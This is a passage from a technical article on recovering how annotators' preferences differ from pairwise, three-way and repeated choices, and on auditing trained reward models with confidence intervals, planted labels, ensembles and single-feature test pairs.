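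The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is exactly τ/2. In the running example, an annotator who chooses D 88% of the time gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.21. Two different people disagree with probability 0.50, so the difference is 0.29, which is half of τ = 0.58. Asking 100 people the same question twice, alongside a large set of ordinary labels, would give an estimate of τ with a standard error of about 0.08. The developer can therefore collect repeats in a small calibration set instead of doubling the labeling budget.

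The main weakness is the assumption that a person's two answers are independent, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If 58% of a completely indifferent group did so, the group would show 21% self-disagreement and look exactly like the running example. Waiting between the two questions should reduce this effect. Swapping the order of the responses helps detect people who always pick whichever comes first and would otherwise look perfectly consistent, because they contradict themselves when the order changes.

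Even without these problems, persistent disagreement may come from lasting differences in how people interpret the task, as Saravanan and colleagues note, rather than from differences in values. Low persistent disagreement is ambiguous too, because annotators who overlook a hidden difference may answer at random both times.

τ also doesn't measure the spread of the weights directly. It is 0.93 for B and E instead of 0.58, although the same people are answering, because the larger difference makes their choices more consistent. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance in reward gaps by dividing the variance in choice probabilities by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. This approximation works for small gaps. In the running example, it gives 2.3 for D and B instead of the true variance of 4, and 3.7 for E and B instead of 16. Recovering the full distribution of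 weights requires richer data, such as the same annotator's answers to different questions, or the three-way choices studied in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026).

### Letting annotators decline to choose

An abstain option distinguishes annotators who have no preference from those who lean one way at random each time, because the share who abstain is α. Repeated comparisons do not distinguish these two groups. However, the abstain option leaves τ undetermined, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeated comparisons and an abstain option.

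Saravanan and colleagues tested this in simulations where a rule chose, for each pair, whether to average out the disagreement as noise, personalise the response or ask for more information. With only 512 pooled labels per pair, the rule did little better than chance. Data from repeated questions let it identify the pairs that called for personalising, and abstentions let it identify those that called for more information, but it reliably recovered all three decisions only with both. The researchers generated all the data from the models in their proofs, so the tests confirm the formulas but do not show how people would respond to repeated questions or an abstain button.

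An abstain option also protects the estimate of μ. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference between D and B, and the rest are evenly divided. If those without a preference pick the response shown first 75% of the time when they have to choose, that response wins 60% of the comparisons and looks better. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel the effect of this habit, but not the effect of a habit of picking the longer response.

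A single "no preference" button still merges people who find D and B equally comforting with people who cannot weigh comfort against an unwanted mention of prayer. A developer might want to treat the two cases differently. Saravanan and colleagues show that data from one button identify only the combined share of ties and incomparable pairs, whereas data from separate buttons identify each share. Their model assumes that offering the button does not change how people with a preference answer. But an annotator who slightly prefers D may press it to save effort, which would make α too high and remove some weak preferences from the data.

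## Recovering the spread of preferences with three-way choices and annotator identities

A developer can also detect a division by adding a third response to the question. Suppose annotators see B, D and E together and pick a favourite. Under Luce's rule, they choose each response with probability proportional to e^r.

| Annotators | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of +2 on religious content | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
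| Weight of −2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Both halves together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| A population that doesn't care about religious content | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every pairwise rate among these responses is 50% in both the divided population and the indifferent one, but the three-way shares differ widely. D is the middle option, and people with a strong preference in either direction usually pick one of the ends. Someone with weight w picks D with probability 1/(1 + e^w + e^−w), which is the same for w and −w. D's share therefore reflects the strength of people's preferences, regardless of direction.

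A hundred annotators would be enough to tell the two populations apart, since about 12 would pick D in one and 33 in the other. Each annotator needs to answer only once, and the developer doesn't need to know who gave which answer. The same question also separates the two populations from earlier that gave identical pairwise rates. D's share is 12% if 60% of people have a weight of +2 and 40% have −2, and 29% if 20% have +2 and the rest have 0.

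Different populations can still produce the same shares on one menu (a set of responses shown together). The shares would also be 44%, 12% and 44% if 35% of people didn't care about religious content and the other 65% had overwhelming preferences, half in each direction. To rule this out, the developer has to change the menu. Suppose annotators choose between A, B and a version of B with half as much religious content as D. The new response gets 37% of the choices in the running example and 44% in the alternative population, because a small amount of religious content sways only people who feel strongly about it.

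### The random coefficients logit theorem

Economists call a choice model with weights that vary between people a random coefficients logit, or mixed logit. Let d_j be the feature difference between response j and a reference response on the same menu. The pooled share of response j is then

P_j = ∫ f(w) · e^(w·d_j) / (1 + Σ e^(w·d_k)) dw,

where f is the distribution of weights in the population, the sum runs over the other responses, and the 1 stands for the reference response.

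Researchers had fitted such models for about 30 years, usually assuming that f was normal, before anyone showed that the choices themselves determine f. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that they do, whatever the shape of f, under these conditions:

- The menu has at least three options.
- The feature differences can take every value in some open region around zero, however small. (At zero, all the responses on the menu have the same features.)
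- The weights are independent of the features, so the responses people see are unrelated to what they like.
- The moments of f are finite and don't grow too fast. If m_l is the average of ‖w‖^l, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This is Carleman's condition, and it guarantees that no other distribution has the same moments.

Carleman's condition is the easiest to accept, because normal distributions satisfy it and it isn't needed if people's weights have a known limit. Independence fails when annotators write their own prompts, or when an algorithm uses each person's earlier answers to pick their next question, unless the analysis accounts for this. The second condition requires features that vary continuously, so the five responses in the running example don't meet it.

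### Reading the moments from small changes

An earlier working paper, *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009), proves identification by recovering the moments of f one at a time from how the shares change near zero.

Take a menu with two responses that have the same features and a third that differs from them by t in a single feature. Someone with weight w on that feature picks the third response with probability e^(tw)/(2 + e^(tw)). Expanding this around t = 0 and averaging over people gives

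share = 1/3 + (2/9)·t·E[w] + (1/27)·t²·E[w²] − (1/81)·t³·E[w³] − …

The slope of the share at zero gives the average weight, and the curvature gives the average squared weight. Higher derivatives give higher moments, and changing several features at once gives averages of products such as E[w₁w₂]. Bajari and colleagues prove that none of the derivatives of the choice formula is zero when there are three or more options, so every moment can be recovered. The moments then determine f by Carleman's condition.

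The same expansion for a two-way choice is

share = 1/2 + (1/4)·t·E[w] − (1/48)·t³·E[w³] + …

The even powers of t drop out, and so do E[w²] and E[w⁴]. In the running example, the average weight on religious content is 0 and the average squared weight is 4. Two-way choices that vary only religious content identify the average weight, which would also be 0 in an indifferent population, but not the average squared weight.

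The third option supplies the missing term because it stops opposing preferences from canceling, as they would if annotators chose only between B and D. When annotators choose among A, B and D, about 79% of those who like religious content pick D, while those who dislike it mostly split their choices between A and B. As a result, D gets 43% of the choices instead of a third.

Two-way choices can still be enough under extra assumptions. Bajari and colleagues show that if people's weights on different features are statistically independent, the missing moments follow from the odd ones, for example

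E[w₂²] = E[w₁w₂²] / E[w₁].

With warmth as the first feature and religious content as the second, the formula gives 4/1 = 4, which is correct. It needs a feature that people like or dislike on average, because otherwise it divides by zero. It also assumes that preferences for the two features are independent, which is a strong assumption because people who want religious content in a condolence message may well want warmth too.

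### What small differences cost in labels

In theory the region around zero can be arbitrarily small, but the effects to be measured shrink with it. For the menu of A, B and D, where t is 1, D's share in the divided population is 43%, and about 105 annotators are enough to put that two standard errors above a third. If the third response had only a tenth as much religious content as D, its share would be 33.5%, and the same test would need about 410,000 annotators.

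Higher moments take even more labels to estimate. Halving t multiplies the number of labels needed by 16 for the second moment and by 256 for the fourth. At t = 0.1, the fourth moment changes the share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and detecting that change would take about 13 billion labels even if the developer already knew the second moment.

Larger differences give a much stronger signal, but then all the moments affect the share at once. Separating the moments depends on the logistic curve being right far from zero, or on an assumption about f, such as a small number of types. Bajari and colleagues point out that the problem can be "ill-posed" even when the distribution of weights is identified, meaning that very different distributions imply almost the same choice rates. A developer could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still have too little data to tell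 a population with two camps from one with a smooth range of opinion.

### EM-DPO and the personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues brought the theorem into language model training. They also developed a method, EM-DPO, that assumes a fixed number K of annotator types and trains one policy for each. It starts with K copies of the model and a first guess at who belongs to which type, then alternates between two steps:

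1. For each annotator, it calculates the probability of belonging to each type, given how well that type's current policy predicts the annotator's choices.
2. It retrains each policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by these probabilities, and updates the estimated size of each type.

If the two types in the running example were already known, someone who picked E from B, D and E would have a 98% probability of belonging to the religious type. Someone who picked D would be equally likely to belong to either type. When a person gives several answers, the method multiplies the likelihoods of those answers, so the data must show which answers came from the same person.

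To test three-way choices, the researchers simulated people choosing the phrase that best fits their personality. Each simulated person had one of three profiles over five personality traits. The first two profiles were exact opposites, each held by 30% of people, and the remaining 40% had the third. Each person answered one question by choosing from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained policies predicted the choices of people with each profile.

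| Training method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies trained with the true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts. But for the first type it closed only about a quarter of the gap between two-way EM-DPO and training with the true types, and for its opposite only about 15%. Accuracy on the third type was slightly lower. Some of the gain may have come from each three-way answer carrying more information, rather than from identification. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting point and that real preferences probably lie on a continuum rather than in K separate types.

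Two-way choices are sometimes enough if the population is restricted to a few types. In their survey of the Bradley–Terry model, Fang and colleagues report that two types with separate scores for each response are "generically" identifiable if there are at least five responses and annotators compare every pair. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible populations. An even split between two types with opposite scores is one of these exceptions, and populations close to it would be very hard to distinguish in practice.

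The survey also reports that if everyone ranks the same n responses, the data do not identify a mixture of (n + 1)/2 or more types. Three responses are therefore too few even for two types, so a developer needs several menus.

### Correlated utilities

A different model leads to the same advice. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives every response a normally distributed utility that varies from person to person, and lets the utilities be correlated. In the running example, the utilities of D and E would be positively correlated relative to B, because people who like one tend to like the other. Such correlations let a developer predict someone's opinion of E from their opinion of D.

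They prove that pairwise choices never determine the correlations if there are three or more responses. For instance, if all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three responses determine the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit.

The first step of the proof combines two-way and three-way shares to find how often people rank the responses in a given order. Anyone who prefers D to B but does not pick D from all three must rank E first, so the share with the order E, D, B is

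(share picking D from B and D) − (share picking D from B, D and E).

In the running example, this share is 50% − 12% = 38%, compared with 17% in an indifferent population. Three responses can be ranked in six such orders, and the shares of these orders determine the shape of the normal distribution.

The number of choices needed grows roughly as n²/ε², for n responses and an error of ε. For 1,000 responses and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The proven upper bound also grows very steeply if some orders are rare. The method therefore suits a fixed catalogue of items better than language model output, where most responses appear only once.

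Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by giving it a person's ranking of four items and having it predict which of two other items that person preferred. The logit in the table assumes uncorrelated utilities. The figures are median accuracies.

| Data | Logit | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, correlations of ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
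| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Sushi, where everyone ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

On real data, the correlated model trained on pairs did worse than the logit. The pairs gave it no information about correlations, and in simulations it fitted correlations that did not exist. Trained on best-of-three data, it did only slightly better than the logit, because some items were more popular than others and popularity already predicted most choices.

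The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose a two-item sushi menu. The logit model picked two kinds of tuna, the items with the highest average utility. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who don't care for tuna. A developer deciding which drafts to show a user faces a similar choice.

### Rankings without features

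The positive results so far rely on features, a known curve or a normal distribution. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) uses none of these. In its model, each person has some ranking of the options. The analyst knows what share of people choose each option from every possible menu, and wants to find the share of people with each ranking.

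With three options, the same subtraction that gave 38% above recovers the spread of preferences. This isn't possible with four options, because there are 24 possible rankings and the choice shares provide at most 23 independent equations. With seven options, there are 5,040 rankings and at most 430 equations.

Four condolence messages illustrate what is missing. Two are warm and two are cold, and each pair has one secular and one religious message. Everyone prefers either warm message to either cold one.

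| Population | Half the people rank them | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | warm secular, warm religious, cold secular, cold religious | warm religious, warm secular, cold religious, cold secular |
| Crossed | warm secular, warm religious, cold religious, cold secular | warm religious, warm secular, cold secular, cold religious |

In both populations, people split evenly between the two warm messages and between the two cold ones, and never choose a cold message when a warm one is available. Every menu therefore has the same choice shares in both populations, so the shares do not show whether people who want religious content in a warm message also want it in a cold one.

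This doesn't contradict the random coefficients theorem, because a linear reward excludes the crossed population by assumption. The two pairs have the same feature difference, so a person with a positive weight on religious content must prefer the religious version in both. The normal model is also restrictive, since it describes four responses with 8 free numbers, while an arbitrary distribution of rankings needs 23. Sher and colleagues show that the weaker assumption that everyone prefers more of each feature does not identify the distribution of rankings when there are four or more options and none is at least as good as another on every feature.

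### Bounds on the share with each ranking

Choice shares still limit how rankings can be distributed in the population. Sher and colleagues find these limits by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of people with each ranking, which must be zero or more, add up to 1 and reproduce the observed choices. They then compute the largest and smallest possible share of people with any property that interests the developer.

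For the four messages, the share of people who prefer the secular version in both pairs could be anything from 0 to 50%. If 80% had chosen the secular version of the warm message and 70% had chosen the secular version of the cold one, the bounds would be 50% and 70%. More labels on the same menus would not narrow these bounds. The method also works when annotators see only some of the menus, but the number of unknowns soon becomes unmanageable, since ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings.

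Some useful quantities don't need bounds. Adding and subtracting choice shares from different menus in the right pattern gives the exact share of people who put a given response in each position. These sums are called Block–Marschak polynomials. The share of people who rank E last among B, D and E, for example, is

1 − (share picking E over B) − (share picking E over D) + (share picking E from all three),

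or 1 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.44 = 44%. E also comes first for 44% of people. A developer could use this calculation to find polarising responses without assuming anything about features or curves. The rankings do include each person's random error on the day, so in this case the 44% slightly understates the half of the population whose reward for E is lowest.

If people report complete rankings, the developer can simply count them. That requires many people to rank the same responses, but InstructGPT's procedure had a single contractor rank the responses to a prompt.

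### Several different questions per annotator

A single answer from each person cannot show whether a preference lasts. If everybody's weight on religious content were +2 on half of all days and −2 on the others, the three-way shares would again be 44%, 12% and 44%. To distinguish this from lasting differences between people, the developer has to record who answered and ask each person more than once.

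One way to do this is to repeat the same question, but people may remember their first answer, so a different question about the same feature can be used instead. Suppose each annotator compares B with D and later compares a secular and a religious reply to another prompt, where the replies differ in religious content as much as B and D do. If the weights in the running example stay the same between the two comparisons, 79% of people will choose the same side both times. If everyone is indifferent, or changes their mind from day to day, only 50% will. The test assumes that one weight applies to both prompts, so someone who welcomes prayer in a condolence message but not in a recipe would count as inconsistent.

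With enough different questions, the developer can learn each person's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues state that the feature differences a person has seen must span every direction. This is the earlier rank condition applied to one person at a time.

The condition treats each person's choice probabilities as known, but a single answer gives little information about a probability. If a person's weight on religious content is 2 and the developer knows their other weights, the developer needs about 38 comparisons like the one between B and D to estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.5. Learning only whether the weight is positive or negative takes far fewer, because the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time.

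Offering three responses instead of two can make each choice more informative. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies optimal design to one user's choices among K options. In the running example, a choice among B, D and E gives about 1.5 times as much information about a weight of 2 as a choice between B and D. But for someone who doesn't care about religious content, a choice between B and E is 1.5 times as informative as the three-way choice.

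Fitting a full reward model to one person remains impractical. A representation with 4,096 coordinates needs at least 4,096 independent comparisons from each annotator, and many more to average out random errors. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per annotator.

### Sharing structure between people

Personalised reward models get around this by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) writes each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared base functions. Its method, PReF, learns these functions from many annotators' choices, each labelled with the annotator who made it. For a new user, it estimates only a handful of weights, which takes 10 to 20 answers, and it chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them.

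In tests where language models simulated the users, PReF needed five answers from a new user to outperform a standard reward model. With real users, its tailored responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but the win rate alone does not measure how well the method captured individual differences, because a reward model can also improve responses in ways that everybody likes.

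The base functions have no fixed meaning. In the running example, one could be length plus warmth and the other religious content, with weights of (1, 2) for half the annotators and (1, −2) for the rest. The base functions could also be the two groups' complete rewards, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the implied choices would be the same. Shenfeld and colleagues note that changing the weights can undo any invertible mixing of the base functions, so a developer should not read a single base function as "religiosity" without further evidence.

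*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure but requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. If the base functions are the two groups' rewards, the model can only give a new user a weight on religious content between −2 and +2, so it cannot represent someone with a weight of −4, however many questions they answer.

A larger problem arises if the people in the training data all agreed about a feature, for example if they all had a weight of +2 on religious content. Their choices would support only one base function, length plus warmth plus twice the religious content. The model could not fit a new user who dislikes religious content but likes warmth. It could only scale the whole reward down or reverse it, and reversing it would wrongly imply that the user dislikes warmth too. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) has this limitation by design,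 because it gives each worker one coefficient between −1 and 1 that multiplies a common reward. That can be enough to find careless or contrary workers, but it cannot describe people who disagree about one feature and agree about the rest. Reversing the signs of the reward and every coefficient also leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to assume that most workers are not contrary.

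Personalisation also increases the number of constants that comparisons cannot identify. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding a different amount to the reward for each combination of user and prompt changes no predicted choice. This matters for methods that try to save labels by scoring single responses, because they need one user's scores to be comparable across prompts.

With so few answers per person, the estimated weights are uncertain, and a single best estimate does not show this. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps track of the uncertainty by representing each user's weights as a probability distribution. In the running example, after one vote for D over B, there is still a 12% chance that the annotator dislikes religious content, so sending them E would be a real risk.

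*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) claims, more pessimistically, that a model cannot adapt to unfamiliar people from two-way choices alone, even with unlimited data. But it proves this only for a simplified one-layer transformer, which averages a person's answers, each multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features, and applies a fixed linear map to the result. The average depends nonlinearly on the person's weights, so no fixed linear map can recover the weights for everyone. This limit comes from the model's architecture rather than from the two-way choices. If the feature differences span every direction, different weights always give different averages, and ordinary logistic regression on the same answers would recover the weights.

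Their remedy could still be useful. They also use the time each person took to answer, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. A quick choice of D over B then suggests a larger weight than a slow choice does, so each person might need to answer fewer questions. For long responses, a developer would first have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

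## Testing a trained reward model for what its data left undetermined

Many developers start with a dataset someone else collected and a reward model trained on it, so they cannot choose the pairs or the form of the question. They can still audit the model in four steps: calculate intervals for reward differences, retrain on invented preferences, compare models that fit equally well, and test pairs that vary one feature at a time.

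### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it scores the winner higher in held-out labelled pairs. This catches overfitting, but the held-out pairs come from the same candidate pool as the training pairs, so they lack the same contrasts the training pairs lack. Suppose annotators compare only A, B and C, with each pair compared equally often. A model with the right weights on length and warmth then scores the winner higher 65% of the time, the highest accuracy possible, whether its weight on religious content is −3, 0 or 3.

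Liu and colleagues also warn that held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee good results once a policy is optimized to produce high-scoring responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance as poorly understood.

### Intervals for reward differences

Rank and connectivity checks show whether a contrast is missing or weak. An interval shows how much that matters for a particular pair of responses. Let L(r) be the average loss of a reward r on the labels, and let r̂ be the fitted reward. The developer considers every reward that satisfies

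L(r) ≤ L(r̂) + ε

and stays within a stated limit on its weights. Statisticians call the set of models that fit about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of r(y) − r(y') in this set.

If annotators compare only A, B and C, and the weight on religious content can be anything from −3 to 3, the chance that D beats B could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A fit that penalises large weights would set this weight to 0 and predict 50%, the same as if annotators had compared D with B and split evenly.

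The table shows how the interval changes when the like-minded annotators compare D with B. It uses ε = 1.92/n, where n is the total number of labels, which gives roughly a 95% confidence interval if the labels are independent and the model is correct.

| Labels on D and B | Chance that D beats B | What sets the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 95% | The limit on the weight |
| 17 of 20 choose D | 66% to 95% | Labels below, the limit above |
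| 176 of 200 choose D | 83% to 92% | Labels |

With 20 labels, every acceptable reward already puts D ahead. In economic theory, *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) requires the same kind of unanimity before calling a preference identified.

The developer should always report the limit on the weights, since without labels on D and B it determines the whole answer. A limit of 1 would narrow the first interval to 27–73%, and a limit of 5 would widen it to 1–99%. The tolerance ε is also a choice, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that it depends on the application. The tolerance can apply to loss or to accuracy, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) points out that models close to the best on one can differ a lot from models close to the best on the other. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 leaves accuracy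 unchanged but turns a predicted 73% into nearly 100%, so for an interval on choice probabilities, the tolerance should apply to loss.

For linear models fitted by least squares, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best fit, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes. This is approximately true of a linear reward with the logistic loss too, so the interval for a pair with feature difference d is about

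ŵ·d ± √(2ε · dᵀM⁻¹d),

where M is the information matrix averaged over labels. If the data lack a direction, the ellipsoid extends forever in that direction and only the limit on the weights cuts it off.

Nobody can search every setting of a large neural network, so *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) approximates the set with a finite number of models. A developer interested in one pair can search more directly by retraining the model twice, once with an extra term that pushes D's score up relative to B's and once with a term that pushes it down. Each version counts if its loss stays within the tolerance. The true interval is at least as wide as the one this search finds, so a narrow result may only mean that the search stopped too early.

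Intervals also depend on the model's assumptions. Refitting with a different link function tests one of these. Another is that all annotators share the same reward. If 200 annotators from the evenly divided population split 100 to 100 between D and B, a model that assumes a shared reward gives an interval of 43–57% for the probability of choosing D, although each annotator's own probability is either 12% or 88%.

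### Planted preferences

Another test keeps the pairs but replaces the labels. The developer picks a rule, such as "choose the more religious response", relabels every pair with it, retrains the reward model in the usual way, and checks whether the new model follows the rule on fresh pairs. If the training pairs contain only A, B and C, the rule never favours either response, so the labels are random and the model cannot learn the rule.

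The developer should also plant the reverse of each rule, because a pretrained model may already lean towards the original rule. Suppose a model trained on the religious rule picks the more religious response in 80% of test pairs, and a model trained on the reverse rule still picks it in 75%. Reversing the labels has then changed the rate by only five percentage points. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which tests a method for summarising preference data as written principles, uses a similar design. It has three sets of 30 pairs: one labelled by rules that the base language model already favours, one by the reverse of those rules, and one by rules unrelated to its preferences.

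The relabelled PRISM data described earlier are a large planted-preference test, and they show why the labeller needs checking. On 120 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand, their GPT-4o judge was right 85.8% of the time about secular-rational versus traditional values, but only 78.3% of the time about self-expression versus survival values. If a model fails to learn a planted rule, the cause may be the judge's errors or the training settings. To check the settings, it helps to plant a rule that the pairs clearly cover, such as "choose the longer response", and confirm that the model learns it.

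If these checks succeed but the model still can't learn a rule from clean labels, it is unlikely to learn the same preference from people's noisier labels. If it does learn the rule, then the pairs contain the contrast and training can use it, but we still don't know what the original annotators wanted or whether they noticed the feature.

A developer can also invent annotators who disagree. If half follow the religious rule and half follow its reverse, a standard reward model should learn roughly no preference. A method for detecting divided preferences should find the two known groups. If it can't, the developer has little reason to trust it when it finds no division among real annotators.

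### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Training several reward models on the same labels gives a rough picture of the Rashomon set. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, made by fine-tuning each of five copies of T5, pretrained with different seeds, five times. At the largest of three model sizes, their accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

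Averaging the models' scores reduced their errors. When a single one of the largest reward models picked the best summary from many samples, a still larger reward model scored its choice above an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

Averaging reward models did not remove the errors they shared. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists, so the labels gave no evidence that people preferred lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the responses were lists for policies trained on three of the five reward models, and for the policy trained on their average.

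A simple calculation shows why the spread between models can understate their error. Suppose each model's error on a reward gap has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of n models then has an error variance of

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

whereas the variance between models is only v · (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, the standard deviation between models is about a third of a single model's typical error, and training more models barely improves the average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble approaches the best achievable reward as the ensemble grows, but only if the members are unbiased. It also notes that members fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors.

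The developer should compare reward gaps instead of raw scores, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The spread on uncompared contrasts also needs a baseline, since models differ a little even on pairs that the data cover well. If the standard deviation across models is 0.3 for gaps on ordinary held-out pairs and 2 for the gap between D and B, training noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

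### Agreement that comes from a common prior

Reward models can agree about D and B because the labels determine the answer or because the models all started with the same bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Ten reward models built on Llama with different fine-tuning seeds might well agree on "Freedom", and the developer could mistake this agreement for evidence of what the annotators preferred.

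When the researchers trained their own reward models on up to 106,000 comparisons, the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Larger datasets reduced the final gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. Even with that many, a gap remained between models built on Qwen, a third family, and those built on either of the other two. These tests used one-word answers, which are unlike most responses in preference data, so the number of comparisons needed for longer responses could be quite different.

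An ensemble should therefore include several families of base model. Even then, agreement among its members would not be conclusive, because different families are trained on much of the same text. For example, reward models built on the 21 mostly secular-leaning models in the Community Alignment study could all give E a low score even if no annotator had seen a religious response.

Planted preferences help the developer find the source of the agreement. If the models still agree about D and B after the developer reverses the training labels, the labels did not produce that agreement. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Once the developer has ruled out training noise, disagreement means that the data and the shared parts of the training procedure do not determine the gap between D and B.

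### Pairs that vary one feature at a time

None of these tests shows whether the reward model is right about a contrast missing from its training comparisons. Checking this requires new human judgments, preferably on pairs that differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

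Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time overall. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of cases, but people preferred them too, so the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. A single-feature test therefore needs a human baseline to distinguish a model's bias from a preference that people share.

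The size of the human majority also matters. When people are evenly divided, the majority vote of three people is close to a coin flip, and any model will disagree with it about half the time. The developer should report how people split and, ideally, who chose what.

Later work shows that length bias can change direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. An older model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes scoring them below a concise wrong answer. In a separate test, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

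A reward model that overcorrects for a feature can still score well on a test set that varies the feature in only one direction. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the effect on RM-Bench of adjusting a reward model for length alone. The answer with the more elaborate style is wrong in that benchmark's Hard pairs and correct in its Easy pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
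| Without the adjustment | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| With the length adjustment | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The model had largely exchanged one bias for its opposite, although the Hard result alone would suggest a 30-point improvement. These figures come from a single run. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting length can also shift optimisation towards other features, such as sycophancy and expressed confidence, so the developer should repeat all the tests after any correction.

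Single-feature sets cover only the features somebody thought to include. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) addresses this by automating the search for biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices and filters them with counterfactual rewrites. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by one model, which a developer could then test with human annotators.

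Differences between people need a separate test. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well models predict a particular user's preferences, the best model tested scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Models given no information about the user still did better than chance, because individual preferences partly overlap with general ones. A score of 70% on such a benchmark may therefore reflect little knowledge of individual users.

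### A short reporting template

Much of this audit depends on facts that only the people who collected the data know. They could publish these facts in four fields. The last column shows what the entries might look like for Community Alignment.

| Field | What to report | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Models, prompts, sampling settings, edits and any filtering | On the first turn, three responses from a request for diverse values and one default response |
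| Directions covered | Features that vary, number of pairs for each, rank and connectivity, and intervals for disputed contrasts with their limits and tolerance | Values vary by design; agreement with the user differs in about a third of the English pairs studied |
| Question format | Number of responses shown, options to tie or abstain, and repeated questions | Choice of one favourite from four, with written reasons for 44% of comparisons |
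| Annotator linkage | Whether labels carry an anonymous annotator code, comparisons per person, and overlap between people | Labels linked to annotators; median of 67 comparisons each; at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts |

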